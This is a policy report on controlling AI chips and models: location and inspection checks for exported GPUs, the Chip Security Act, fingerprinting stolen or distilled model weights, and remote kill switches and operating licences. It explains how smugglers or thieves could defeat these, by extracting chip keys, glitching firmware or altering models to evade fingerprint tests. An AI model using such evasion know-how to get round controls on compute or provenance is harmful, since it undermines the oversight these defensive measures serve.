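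Inspectors can visit a site and examine the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but it is expensive, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, is short of money and staff. Inspectors also need an accurate list of the chips that should be there. To guard against dummy servers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and looking for signs of label tampering. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its cryptographic key.

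Video inspections cost less, but a company could show the inspector fake video, perhaps generated by AI. An inspector can make this harder by asking the staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe a cheaper method, in which a few serial numbers are picked at random and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056 GPUs), so removing a few more would not disrupt them much.

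A small number of random requests can detect a large diversion. If a tenth of a large fleet is missing, 20 random requests have an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 18%. Random requests would probably have exposed a diversion as large as the one alleged in the Super Micro case, but would probably miss a dealer who diverts a few chips.

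All these methods confirm what a company has declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors, who concentrated on declared facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. They recommend running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong, which makes sense given how few inspectors there are.

### Nvidia's software

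In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for its customers. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that a small program on the customer's servers collects basic information about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool doesn't add a satellite receiver to the chip or let Nvidia switch the chip off remotely.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the requirement applies to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs during BIS audits. Nvidia will also inspect equipment after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes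 with new strict guidelines attached*, but it hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. Those customers may be denied official Nvidia partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covers a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify for it.

At the time of the announcement, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. The new requirement therefore matters more than the voluntary uptake did.

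A program on the customer's own servers is useful mainly for customers who intend to comply, since a smuggler won't install it on a server in Shenzhen. But Nvidia and its distributors have records of what they sold, so if a customer bought 10,000 GPUs and the program only ever reports 7,000, an auditor can ask about the other 3,000. A location based on a timed and signed reply would be hard for the customer to falsify, but one that the customer's server reports on its own is little better than the customer's written assurance.

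### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on AI chips that leave the United States. The original bill (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. A looser version, which Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June 2026 (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern.

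Qualifying mechanisms would include a delay check, periodic on-site audits, and regular statements from a trusted company, typically one based in the US, that it can account for all its chips. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and customers, so some chips might comply without a delay check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises an earlier committee version for the word "periodic", because inspections on a predictable schedule give a company time to prepare. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the criticism is sound, and the June text uses the same word. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring inspections at short notice.

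The June text leaves Commerce to decide exactly which companies must carry out the checks. It exempts manufacturers that only make chips to other companies' designs, so the duty could fall on Nvidia but not on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. It also exempts chips inside the United States. Commerce could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it, and could require anyone in the supply chain to provide this information.

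The reporting duty has become weaker. Under the original bill, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes it, companies with permission to export chips had to tell BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in an unauthorised place or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism. The June text says only that Commerce's rule "may include" a duty to report. But the duty it allows is broader in one useful way, because it would apply whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once the company has had reasonable time to fix any fault. A company could then have to report a chip that stopped responding, even if nobody knew where it was.

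Supporters and opponents of the Chip Security Act have argued over kill switches, which the Act doesn't oblige Commerce to require. One clause provides that nothing in the section may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts a chip according to its location). The clause doesn't ban companies from building a kill switch, and another clause preserves Commerce's powers under other laws. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, therefore overstates the clause when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

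The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 in March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that support grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset.

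On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the bill in the final defence package. The text had changed little, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

### The arguments over security and cost

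Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 it said that its chips should have neither kill switches nor backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The usual reply is that a delay check involves neither. The check shows that a particular chip signed a number and how long that took. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Mulligan that this doesn't reveal what the customer is doing with the chip or exactly where it is.

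That answers the objection to kill switches, but location checks still raise other security concerns. A check needs new software on the chip, and any software that answers outside messages may contain a flaw. A foreign intelligence service would also value a central record of where every exported AI chip is. The June text requires Commerce to study new vulnerabilities when it considers stronger mechanisms, and to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity. Both risks seem manageable compared with those of a remote off switch, because someone who hijacked a location check would gain information or falsify a reading but couldn't stop a data centre.

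The objection about cost has become less convincing. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry bodies wrote to Congress that tracking requirements were burdensome and needed a full feasibility study first, according to Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Even the top figure is about half of one per cent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. It excludes what companies would spend on keeping records and investigating false alarms, which may well be more. But Nvidia already requires some of its own customers to use tracking, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

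Another worry is that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report to Washington and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. (China has also raised security objections.) The reply is that better checks could make it easier to sell chips to countries on good terms with both the US and China, because officials would have less reason to refuse a licence. The June text supports this by having Commerce recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness, foreign chips are the cause, and Commerce's existing powers can't solve the problem.

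Commercial interests are easier to see among opponents, since Nvidia loses sales if customers leave. Burga, Grunewald and the CAIS Action Fund all do non-profit AI policy work and don't sell tracking tools. Nvidia supplies one for free, so it now has a reason to prefer a rule that its tool would satisfy.

### How location checks fail

The most serious failure would occur if someone extracted a chip's key and put it in another device. That device could then answer from an approved data centre while the chip worked elsewhere. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Mulligan that Nvidia's keys are on the chip and difficult to remove without highly specialised tools. An ordinary smuggler therefore couldn't carry out the attack, but a government might be able to. A physical fingerprint of the kind Alpay and Alpay measured could provide a second check if it proves reliable for chips of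 the same model.

The landmark servers are another weak point, since whoever controls one can falsify its measurements. Using several servers under different operators reduces the risk.

A chip that isn't connected to the internet can't reply to a location check, although it can still train a model with the other chips in its building. A chip may also fail to reply because it has broken or is sitting in a warehouse. When a chip doesn't reply, an investigator knows which chip to ask about but not where to look for it. Failing to reply would stop a chip from working only if the chip needed a current operating licence.

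Resale through third countries weakens the follow-up to a missed check more than the check itself. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor in a country where the chips arrived legally, and that the shell companies then disappear, so there may be nobody left to question by the time a chip misses its check. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current US law, Nvidia and the server makers generally aren't liable for a reseller's actions unless they knew it intended to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable, but prosecuting them requires an arrest and usually extradition.

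Location checks also don't detect remote use. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Chinese companies renting computing power from data centres abroad. The chips stay in an approved country and pass every check while a company in China trains a model on them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Enforcing it will depend on knowing who the customer is, which location checks can't establish.

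## Recognising a stolen or altered model

A location check can show where a chip is but not which model is running on it, and a model's weights have no device key to check. If the owner obtains a suspect file that nobody has changed, comparing its digest with the original's is enough to identify it, because identical files give identical digests. But changing a single weight changes the digest, and people who take a model have ordinary reasons to change it, such as making it small enough to run on their chips.

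Owners therefore look for a model fingerprint, a trait that is likely to survive such changes. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, and owners plant others. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) calls planted marks watermarks and keeps "fingerprint" for natural traits, but many researchers use "fingerprint" for both. The choice of method depends mainly on the owner's access to the suspect model. An owner who has its weights can compare them directly with the original. If the model runs behind a website, the owner can only send it prompts and study the answers.

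### Comparing weights

Before training a model, developers fill the network with random numbers. These affect what each unit of the network ends up doing, so unit 500 in one model has no particular resemblance to unit 500 in a model that started from different random numbers. But unit 500 in a copy still resembles unit 500 in the original, even after a good deal of further training.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained independently. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the units' original numbering. The result is a p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would agree at least this well by chance.

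Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models of the same design, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the models was Llemma, a descendant of Meta's Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. To check for false positives, they also trained two models on the same data by the same method, but starting from different random numbers. The p-values were scattered widely, as they should be for unrelated models.

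A very small p-value shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first. The result would be the same if the owner's model descended from the suspect model, or if both descended from a third. Dated checkpoints can help the owner show the order. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2, but it did not show who leaked it.

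*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads only part of a model. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, then compares this sample with samples from 37 well-known models. In a test on 13 models with documented parents, it picked the right parent every time, and it produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, so the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. The tool's reports accordingly describe a match as "statistically consistent" with derivation, which is weaker than proof.

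The tool also recognised some compressed copies. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores each weight less precisely to save memory. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of weights, a heavily quantized copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. Merging usually makes each new weight roughly a weighted average of the parents' corresponding weights, so a program can estimate the proportions. The creator of Monarch-7B had published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30% from three parents, and Bin Adil and Aamir's program recovered 37%, 35% and 29%. But the program needs a list of possible parents, and if a true parent isn't on the list, it assigns that parent's share to more distant ancestors.

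A "no match" result doesn't prove that two models are unrelated, because changes to a model's structure can cause the tool to miss a real relationship. For example, SOLAR-10.7B's developers made it by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and the tool reported no match because it can't yet line up models of different depths.

Other measures instead make unrelated models look related. *FNF* (2026) found that CKA, a common measure of how similar two networks' internal responses are, gave high scores even to clearly unrelated models. A similarity score therefore means little unless it is compared with scores for models known to be unrelated.

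Weights can also preserve traces of the hardware used in training. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using…* describes work by UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group. Different types of Nvidia chip divide up the generation of the starting random numbers differently, and the group found the pattern of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the published weights of several Chinese models. The pattern identifies the type of chip, but not where the chips were or whether anyone broke export law.

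### Secret prompts

An owner who can't get a suspect model's weights can still recognise it as a copy if they marked the original before it left their control. To mark it, the owner writes prompts that nobody would type by accident and trains the model to give a particular answer to each. The owner later sends these prompts to the suspect model and counts the matching answers.

Suppose there are 20 secret prompts, an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each marked answer, and the suspect gives 12 of them. If the prompts are independent, the probability that an unrelated model would give at least 12 is:

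P(12 or more) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 12 to 20 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k prompts match. Nearly all of the total comes from exactly 12 matches, which can happen in 125,970 ways, each with a probability of about 10⁻²⁴. Eight wrong answers therefore barely weaken the owner's case.

The 1% chance that an unrelated model gives the marked answer has to come from measurement. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), most unrelated models gave that answer with a probability well under 10%. If the probability were 10%, the same 12 matches would occur by chance with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. That is still tiny for a single suspect, but an owner who tested all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would have about a 15% chance of falsely matching at least one.

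Independence matters even more. It means that an unrelated model that gives one marked answer is no more likely to give the others. If all 20 prompts are variations on one riddle, a model that happens to solve the riddle the owner's way may match on every one. The chance of a false match then rises from 10⁻¹⁹ to close to 1%.

A leak has a similar effect. Someone might post the list of prompts and answers online, where another developer's training program collects it. If the chance of that is one in a million, the chance of a false match is also about one in a million, and the 10⁻¹⁹ hardly matters. An owner can reduce these risks by generating the prompts separately at random and trying them on many unrelated models. Leaving a sealed copy of the list with a third party before releasing the model also makes sense, because otherwise a sceptic could suggest that the owner chose the prompts after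 seeing the suspect model's answers.

*Scalable Fingerprinting* tested its marks on 6 marked models and 14 unmarked ones. Ten prompts were enough for a good balance between catching copies and avoiding false accusations. One prompt was too few because some marked models had lost part of their marks in further training. Fourteen unmarked models are too few to measure a low rate of false accusations directly, so the very small probabilities depend on the calculation and its assumptions.

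Newer methods spread the mark over many ordinary answers, so losing some of them matters less. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) hides a signature across the answers to natural questions and recovers it with an error-correcting code, the kind of mathematics that lets a scratched disc still play. In tests on three models, the signature could still be verified after further training, merging, quantization and pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller).

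### Ordinary answers

If the owner never planted a mark in the model, they can only compare its normal behaviour with the suspect's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends both models the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. Because unrelated models also agree on many prompts, the test also counts how often the suspect agrees with "control" models, which are similar in purpose to the owner's model but are not the suspect's ancestors. It concludes that the suspect derives from the owner's model only if the suspect agrees with that model significantly more than with every control.

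Across more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of its matches were correct. If an owner had acted on every match, 5% to 10% of the accusations would have been false. That share would probably be higher in a search through thousands of mostly unrelated models, because there would be more models to match by mistake. The models tested were also small, with at most 4 billion weights.

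Nikolić and colleagues attribute false matches to similar training data and badly chosen controls. Two medical models trained on similar data may give similar answers although neither was derived from the other. If a suspect model writes computer code and the controls are general chatbots, the suspect will look suspiciously close to any other coding model. Sending more prompts doesn't fix either problem. They attribute most misses to changes so heavy that little of the original model's behaviour is left.

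*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of similar data by using the order in which a model saw its training data. A model tends to remember passages from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The owner measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of a large sample of training passages, then checks whether these probabilities rise with the passages' position in the owner's training run. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a model trained independently on the same passages should not assign higher probabilities to those that came late in the owner's run.

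Researchers tested more than 40 models that other people had adapted from public ones. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Some of the exceptions had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the alterations had also removed much of the original's quality. The test also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation of a widely used research model, which seems to have been trained on a different version of its dataset than the one stated.

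This is the most convincing of the prompt-only tests for a model without planted marks, but the owner needs a record of the training order and, because the effect is faint, may have to send the suspect model millions of tokens. If the model returns only text, the owner must estimate the probabilities from its answers. An outside expert would need some of the training data to check the result, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing a harmless part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

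Most of these success rates come from models that people had altered for ordinary reasons. *Stemma* (2026), which tests a suspect model through its text answers alone, explicitly assumes that nobody has adapted the model to detect the test prompts or change its answers to them. A thief may well do so. Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once considered robust, so the rates are best read as upper limits when someone has reason to hide the model's origin.

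### Distilled models

Distillation means training a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one. The student starts from its own random weights, so it can learn much of what the original does without containing any of the original's weights. Zhu and colleagues' test treats the two models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that compares weights can detect distillation.

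A planted mark can sometimes pass to the student. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), the owner trains a model to build its conclusions on private templates whenever it answers questions in one subject, and the student learns the templates too. The student crossed the threshold for a match when only 5% of its training examples came from the marked subject.

But a mark that survives distillation is weaker evidence that a suspect model contains the owner's weights. The suspect's developer may only have trained it on the owner's outputs, perhaps unknowingly if people had posted them online. If the owner can also get the suspect's weights, comparing them with the original's helps to tell these cases apart, because a direct copy should match in weights as well as behaviour.

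The difference also matters legally, because distillation is a common technique and the usual complaint is that someone broke a service's terms, not that they stole a file. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures are evidence of what the accounts collected from Anthropic's own service, and don't come from tests of the models the companies built.

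In July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios said US intelligence indicated that Moonshot had relied on Anthropic's model Fable. China rejected the claim as unsubstantiated, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has public weights, so Anthropic could compare them with its own. The comparison might reveal copied weights, but it couldn't settle an accusation of distillation.

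### Marks in text

Watermarking a model is different from watermarking the text it produces. To watermark text, the program that runs the model slightly favours certain words according to a secret rule. Anyone who knows the rule can then estimate whether a long enough passage came from that program, without access to the model.

A watermark added by the software that runs a model helps a company recognise text from its own service, but it does little to identify stolen weights because a thief runs them with different software that doesn't add the watermark. Developers can instead train a watermark into the weights, but Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research showing that further training often destroys it.

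Researchers have also tried to recognise a model from unmarked text alone, as an owner might want to do with a suspicious social media account. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most accounts post. Another needed only a few hundred, but the owner had to retrain part of the model several times, and the test stopped working after fairly modest further training of the suspect model. For now, an owner who can only read a suspect model's posts has much weaker evidence than one who can query it.

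### Two disputes

In 2024 two Stanford undergraduates and a colleague released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Other developers soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* reports that the two models had the same structure and configuration file.

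The best evidence concerned a collection of ancient Chinese texts written on bamboo slips. The Tsinghua team had scanned and labelled the slips by hand and had never published the data. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua said in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* that Llama3-V could also read the slips and made the same errors as Tsinghua's model. An unrelated model would have had no obvious way to learn either the readings or the mistakes, so the slips worked like secret prompts, although nobody had planted them for that purpose.

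The students' admission ended the dispute. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that they apologised and acknowledged failing to credit the Chinese researchers. The coding company Cursor made a similar admission in March 2026, after users spotted references to Moonshot's Kimi in its new model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the model was built on Kimi but said that most of the computing power behind the final version had gone into Cursor's own training.

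In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei, in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei did not admit to this. The group measured how widely the weights vary in each layer of a model, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

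Huawei's laboratory replied that it had developed and trained Pangu independently and had not based it on further training of another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The accusers' analysis then disappeared from the site where they had posted it. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat the calculations.

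The correlation is good reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence than the results Zhu and colleagues produce. It is a similarity score, not the probability of a chance match, and the accusers themselves measured the range for unrelated models. A neutral expert could have calculated the score for many more unrelated pairs, especially models with similar designs, and run a second test based on a different trait. Without that, readers had to decide whether to believe anonymous accusers or a company with an obvious interest in denying the charge.

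### After a match

Even a conclusive match doesn't identify the thief. Dozens of employees and contractors may have had access to the same checkpoint, and an intruder could have copied it from any of several servers. An owner who supplies weights to business partners can plant a different mark in each partner's copy. A match then shows whose copy got out, but not whether that partner leaked it or had it stolen.

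A match also doesn't show how many other copies exist. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to check a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, one computer would need 11 years to scan every model on Hugging Face, and a hundred computers would need about six weeks. A large company could do this, but the scan would find only public copies. If a thief runs the model privately, the owner has no weights or outputs to test.

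Recognising a copy also does not let the owner control it. A download site can remove only the copy it hosts. If the model is offered through a website, several companies may be involved in running it. The owner then has to find out which of them can shut it down, and persuade that company to do so or ask a court to order it.

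## Disabling machines and chips from a distance

Before selling a chip or a robot, the maker can build in a way to disable it from a distance. In one basic design, the machine works until it receives a stop command. In the other, it stops by itself unless it keeps renewing an operating licence. The choice matters most if the machine is stolen, because a thief can often block a stop command but can't forge a licence without the licensor's key.

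### Stop commands and operating licences

A stop command is a short signed message that names the machine and includes a number the owner never uses twice. The machine checks the signature and the number, then shuts down. Without the number, someone who had recorded the message could replay it after the owner recovered and restarted the machine. The machine also has to store the command in memory that survives a restart, or a thief could clear it by unplugging the machine.

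*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a kill switch for GPUs. A separate monitor sends a 64-byte encrypted message, and a hardware module then disables or slows the GPU. The module has no software interface that a program could use to get around it.

A stop command can work within seconds, but only if the machine receives it. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) describes officers in London retrieving six phones that a suspected thief had wrapped in foil to block their signals. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) rejects stop commands for AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. An owner who gets no acknowledgement also can't tell whether the machine missed the command or stopped before it could reply.

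A machine with an operating licence stops working if the licence isn't renewed. In Petrie's version, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensor, who signs it. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance. It stops working when the allowance runs out, so the licensor can disable it by withholding signatures.

But the licensor has to know which chips to refuse. If nobody has noticed that chips were diverted to Shenzhen, a front company in Malaysia could pass their random numbers to the licensor and send the licences back. To prevent this, the licensor can also time each chip's replies, as in a location check, and refuse to renew the licence of any chip that may be in the wrong country.

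Many wireless emergency stops for robots are in effect licences that last a very short time. The operator's handset transmits several times a second, and the robot stops if the signal disappears. This works well in a test hall with someone watching, but a machine that has to work out of range needs a licence that lasts longer.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose each licence lasts for a time T, and a connected machine renews it at intervals of r. When renewals stop, the time the machine has left is:

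T − r ≤ time left ≤ T

The same formula applies whether the owner has revoked the licence or a lawful user has lost the connection. Shortening T therefore reduces a thief's working time and a lawful user's safety margin by the same amount. The table compares two values of T for machines that renew every hour.

| | T = 24 hours | T = 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Longest a revoked machine can run | 24 hours | 30 days |
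| Outage a lawful machine is sure to survive | 23 hours | 29 days 23 hours |
| Most computing that 1,000 revoked chips can do | 24,000 chip-hours | 720,000 chip-hours |
| Fewest licences needed in five years | 1,825 | 61 |

If a stolen robot's licence lasts 30 days, the thief has plenty of time to demonstrate the robot to a buyer. If it lasts 24 hours, the robot will probably stop before the sale. But 24-hour licences will also stop every robot in a factory if its connection fails on Friday evening and can't be repaired until Monday.

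A fault at the licensor would be worse because it would affect every customer. If all the machines renew hourly and the licence server fails, those with 24-hour licences will all stop within the same hour, about a day later. With 30-day licences, the licensor has about four weeks to repair the server. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, to leave time to restore contact by satellite link or even carry the licences in on a storage device.

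A licence of a few days seems reasonable for chips in a staffed data centre. A harvester that works beyond mobile coverage may need a licence of several weeks, because the farmer could lose the crop if the machine stopped in the middle of a harvest. Owners can also combine a stop command for machines that are still online with a longer licence for those that aren't. A thief can then use the machine for the full licence period only by disconnecting it before the command arrives.

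### Licences for AI chips

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence from the maker or a regulator. Otherwise it would block the chip. (The Chip Security Act, as drafted in June 2026, doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require anything of this kind.)

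CNAS recommended introducing the locks in stages. Makers would begin with a software update for chips going to countries where diversion was likely. They would then make chips that showed signs of tampering, and eventually chips that resisted tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware security.

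*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the software stage in detail. This stage uses firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence with its own identifier, a valid signature and a higher number than any it has used before. It records that number, then counts down the allowance as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, roughly a week of continuous use on a modern AI chip.

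An owner could save up licences and keep using a chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. The chip also needs to record which licences it has used in memory that an attacker can't rewrite, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory. If each licence takes one bit, five years of daily licences won't fit, but 61 monthly ones might.

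In Petrie's 2025 design, the fresh random number removes the need for this record. The chip also loses its remaining allowance whenever it loses power, so a thief who unplugs it can't use the time left on its licence. The length of the licence therefore matters mainly for chips that stay where they are, such as those in a data centre whose owner has lost permission to use them.

The drawback is that after a power cut at a lawful data centre, every chip needs a new licence at once. If a storm has cut both the power and the network, the chips can't get new licences, whether the old ones were valid for 24 hours or 30 days.

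A chip could slow down when its licence expires instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal from the research organisation RAND under which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, it would be useless for training a large model but might let a lawful user save unfinished work.

### Whether the hardware could withstand tampering

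Anyone who holds a chip can attack it physically, and a lock in firmware is especially vulnerable. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a precisely timed disturbance to a chip's power supply can make it accept altered firmware, unless the chip is protected against this. The attacker can then remove the licence check.

In the 2025 paper, Petrie proposes building thousands of small locks, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block checks its own licence and controls some simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right. To use the chip without a licence, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

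Ansari doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has enough room for protection against physical attacks. But some of that protection is meant to keep secret keys from leaking, and Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip. Even if each block were three times as large, 10,000 of them would add only 1.5% to an H100's transistors. The bigger problem is that the design has not been built. In April 2026 Ansari classed hardware off-switches and remote disabling as technically plausible but without working prototypes.

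How strong the locks need to be depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid licensing costs to look mostly for software flaws, which existing security features can largely address. Well-funded groups could attack selected chips with equipment they can buy. A government laboratory could edit a chip's circuits directly, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. A government could do more damage by inserting a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

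Ansari concludes that a lock can be breakable as long as it makes evasion cost more than compliance and, against governments, leaves evidence that inspectors can find. This standard is sensible for chip smuggling, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips. It is less reassuring for a dangerous robot, because an attacker may need to unlock only one.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone inspects the chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore distinguish enclosures that show signs of opening from ones that permanently disable the chip when someone breaks in. A smuggled chip that no inspector will ever see needs the second kind. But the forum post *Can hardware save us from software* reports that progress on this sort of hardware appears to have stalled for lack of funding and commercial incentive, although a couple of start-ups are working on tamper protection.

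Even a finished hardware design would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading chips, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chipmaker starts. Firmware locks could arrive much sooner, but they are the most exposed to physical attack.

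### The farm machines from Melitopol

Owners of other machines have used remote locks for years. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. Fylyppov and Lister report in CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where satellite positioning traced them to a village. The thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The trade publication Farm Equipment credits the dealer with disabling them.

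The evidence for this story is thin, though it is often told as proof that remote disabling works across a front line. CNN's account of the lock comes from one contact in Melitopol, whom it didn't name for safety reasons, and DW's report relies on CNN. CNN doesn't say how the lock worked or how many of the 27 machines it stopped. The contact also said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and that they could still make some money by selling the harvesters for parts. If the account is right, the lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters, at least for a time, but didn't return the machines to their owner.

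### Phone locks and theft

Phones provide much more data. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. It works like a licence that the phone needs only during setup. If a thief erases a locked phone, Apple's server won't reactivate it without the owner's account details. Blocking the phone's signal with foil therefore doesn't help the thief for long, because an erased phone must contact the server before it can be used again.

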